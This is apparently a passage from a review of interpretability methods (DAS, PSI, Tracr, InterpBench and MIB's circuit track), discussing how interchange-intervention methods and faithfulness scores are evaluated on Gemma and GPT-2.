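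Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. An obvious control would be to run the same search on untrained models, where flexible maps have already produced perfect scores. The concern may be smaller for these entries than for the reversible networks that Sutter and colleagues used, because the feed-forward network is active only during training. But the results come from one team and lack this control, so they are better evidence that DAS can be improved than that non-linear maps are the right way to improve it.

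### Training on the model's own answers

Muratore and Mathis's method, PSI, reduces supervision differently. It needs only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, whereas DAS usually needs paired prompts and predicted answers. For multiple choice, the possible answers are the four labels in the prompt, and the rule is that the swap should make the model's preference among the four positions on the base prompt match its preference on the source prompt.

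The training target is the model's own output on the source prompt. If the model gives 82% of its probability to the second option in that prompt, the swap should make it give 82% to the second option in the base prompt. Nobody has to supply the right answer, and the method can pair prompts at random.

Outside RAVEL, PSI's best layer matches or beats DAS's best layer in 10 of the 12 combinations and is about one point behind in the other two. On RAVEL, it is always behind DAS. Part of PSI's advantage elsewhere came from more data and longer training, and the two methods performed equally well when Muratore and Mathis gave DAS the same amount of both. Most of these results come from a single training run. At the one location where they repeated the experiment three times, the scores varied by about 0.9 points, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better.

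In an experiment on the position variable in Gemma, the paired list contributed little. Full supervision on the list's 108 base prompts gave an IIA of 91.4%, while PSI reached 90.8% with random pairs drawn from all 383 usable prompts. A curated list therefore seems to help mostly by providing a good range of source prompts, which a larger random sample can also provide.

On the science questions, finding what the model represents differs from predicting the right answer, because Gemma gets about a fifth of the training questions wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma's own probabilities and another on the correct answers, then tested both on held-out pairs. When Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, swapping the first subspace transferred that wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the second. But the second was slightly ahead (71.5% against 70.0%)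 on MIB's score, which keeps only questions the model gets right and compares the output with the correct answer. A subspace can therefore score slightly higher on the benchmark while matching the model's actual state less well.

They also tested subspaces trained on letter labels with prompts that used digits. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the swap moved the position in 92–96% of cases. When the base had digits, it did so in only 45–49%, although Gemma answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. DAS showed the same asymmetry, which ordinary test pairs with letters would not have revealed. The subspace apparently holds the position for both kinds of label, but with digits the model's answer does not depend on it alone.

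The objection about training on the quantity being scored still applies to PSI. PSI gets its predicted answers from a different source, but it too selects a subspace by how well swaps reproduce those answers.

### Networks whose algorithms are known

Nobody knows the correct location of a function in an ordinary language model, so a search method's result can't be checked against it. Tracr is one of two tools that provide networks where the location is known. It compiles a program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training, and records where it places each variable. The program is written in a simple language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers.

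This makes Tracr's networks very unlike ordinary ones. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, most of the weights are zero, and everything in the network is related to the program. A search over single neurons can succeed on such a network but fail on a trained model that spreads its variables over many neurons.

InterpBench tries to make the weights more realistic by training networks to contain a given circuit. The training uses interchange interventions. It rewards the network when swapping the component assigned to a variable changes the output as the program predicts, and penalises it when swapping components outside the circuit changes the output.

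These networks are still easier to interpret than ordinary language models in some ways, because their training discourages backup routes and shared components. A method that fails on them probably has a serious problem, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a model trained only to predict text. A network trained to match one program may also happen to match another, as the XOR networks did, so planting an algorithm doesn't rule out others.

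### Scoring a circuit without a hypothesis

MIB's circuit track asks for something different. A method ranks a model's components or connections by importance, and MIB tests the resulting circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Everything outside the circuit receives its activation from a source prompt. The score depends on m, the difference between the logits of the base prompt's answer and the source prompt's answer:

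Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

If m is 5 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being tested, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. MIB combines the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes in two ways. One adds up the faithfulness values, so higher is better. The other adds up their distances from 1, so lower is better.

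The first measure gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. One method scored 3.20 on it for Gemma on the sentences about Mary and John, which is possible only if some of its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The second measure penalises that excess, so it is better for explaining what the model does. Three teams entered eight methods in this track, and Arad and colleagues found no overall winner because the ranking depended on the measure.

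InterpBench shows that even the second measure can disagree with the known answer. Two of the methods compared estimate each connection's importance from gradients. The one that replaces activations with their averages recovered InterpBench's planted circuits better than the other (0.78 against 0.71, where higher is better). But on ordinary models, its circuits were further from the full model's behaviour in ten of 11 comparisons, including 0.29 against 0.03 for GPT-2 on the names task. This may be partly because MIB tests circuits with activations from source prompts, which the other method also uses to estimate importance.

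Neither measure involves a target function. A circuit for the names task can be perfectly faithful whether its components track the position of the repeated name, the name itself, or something nobody has proposed.
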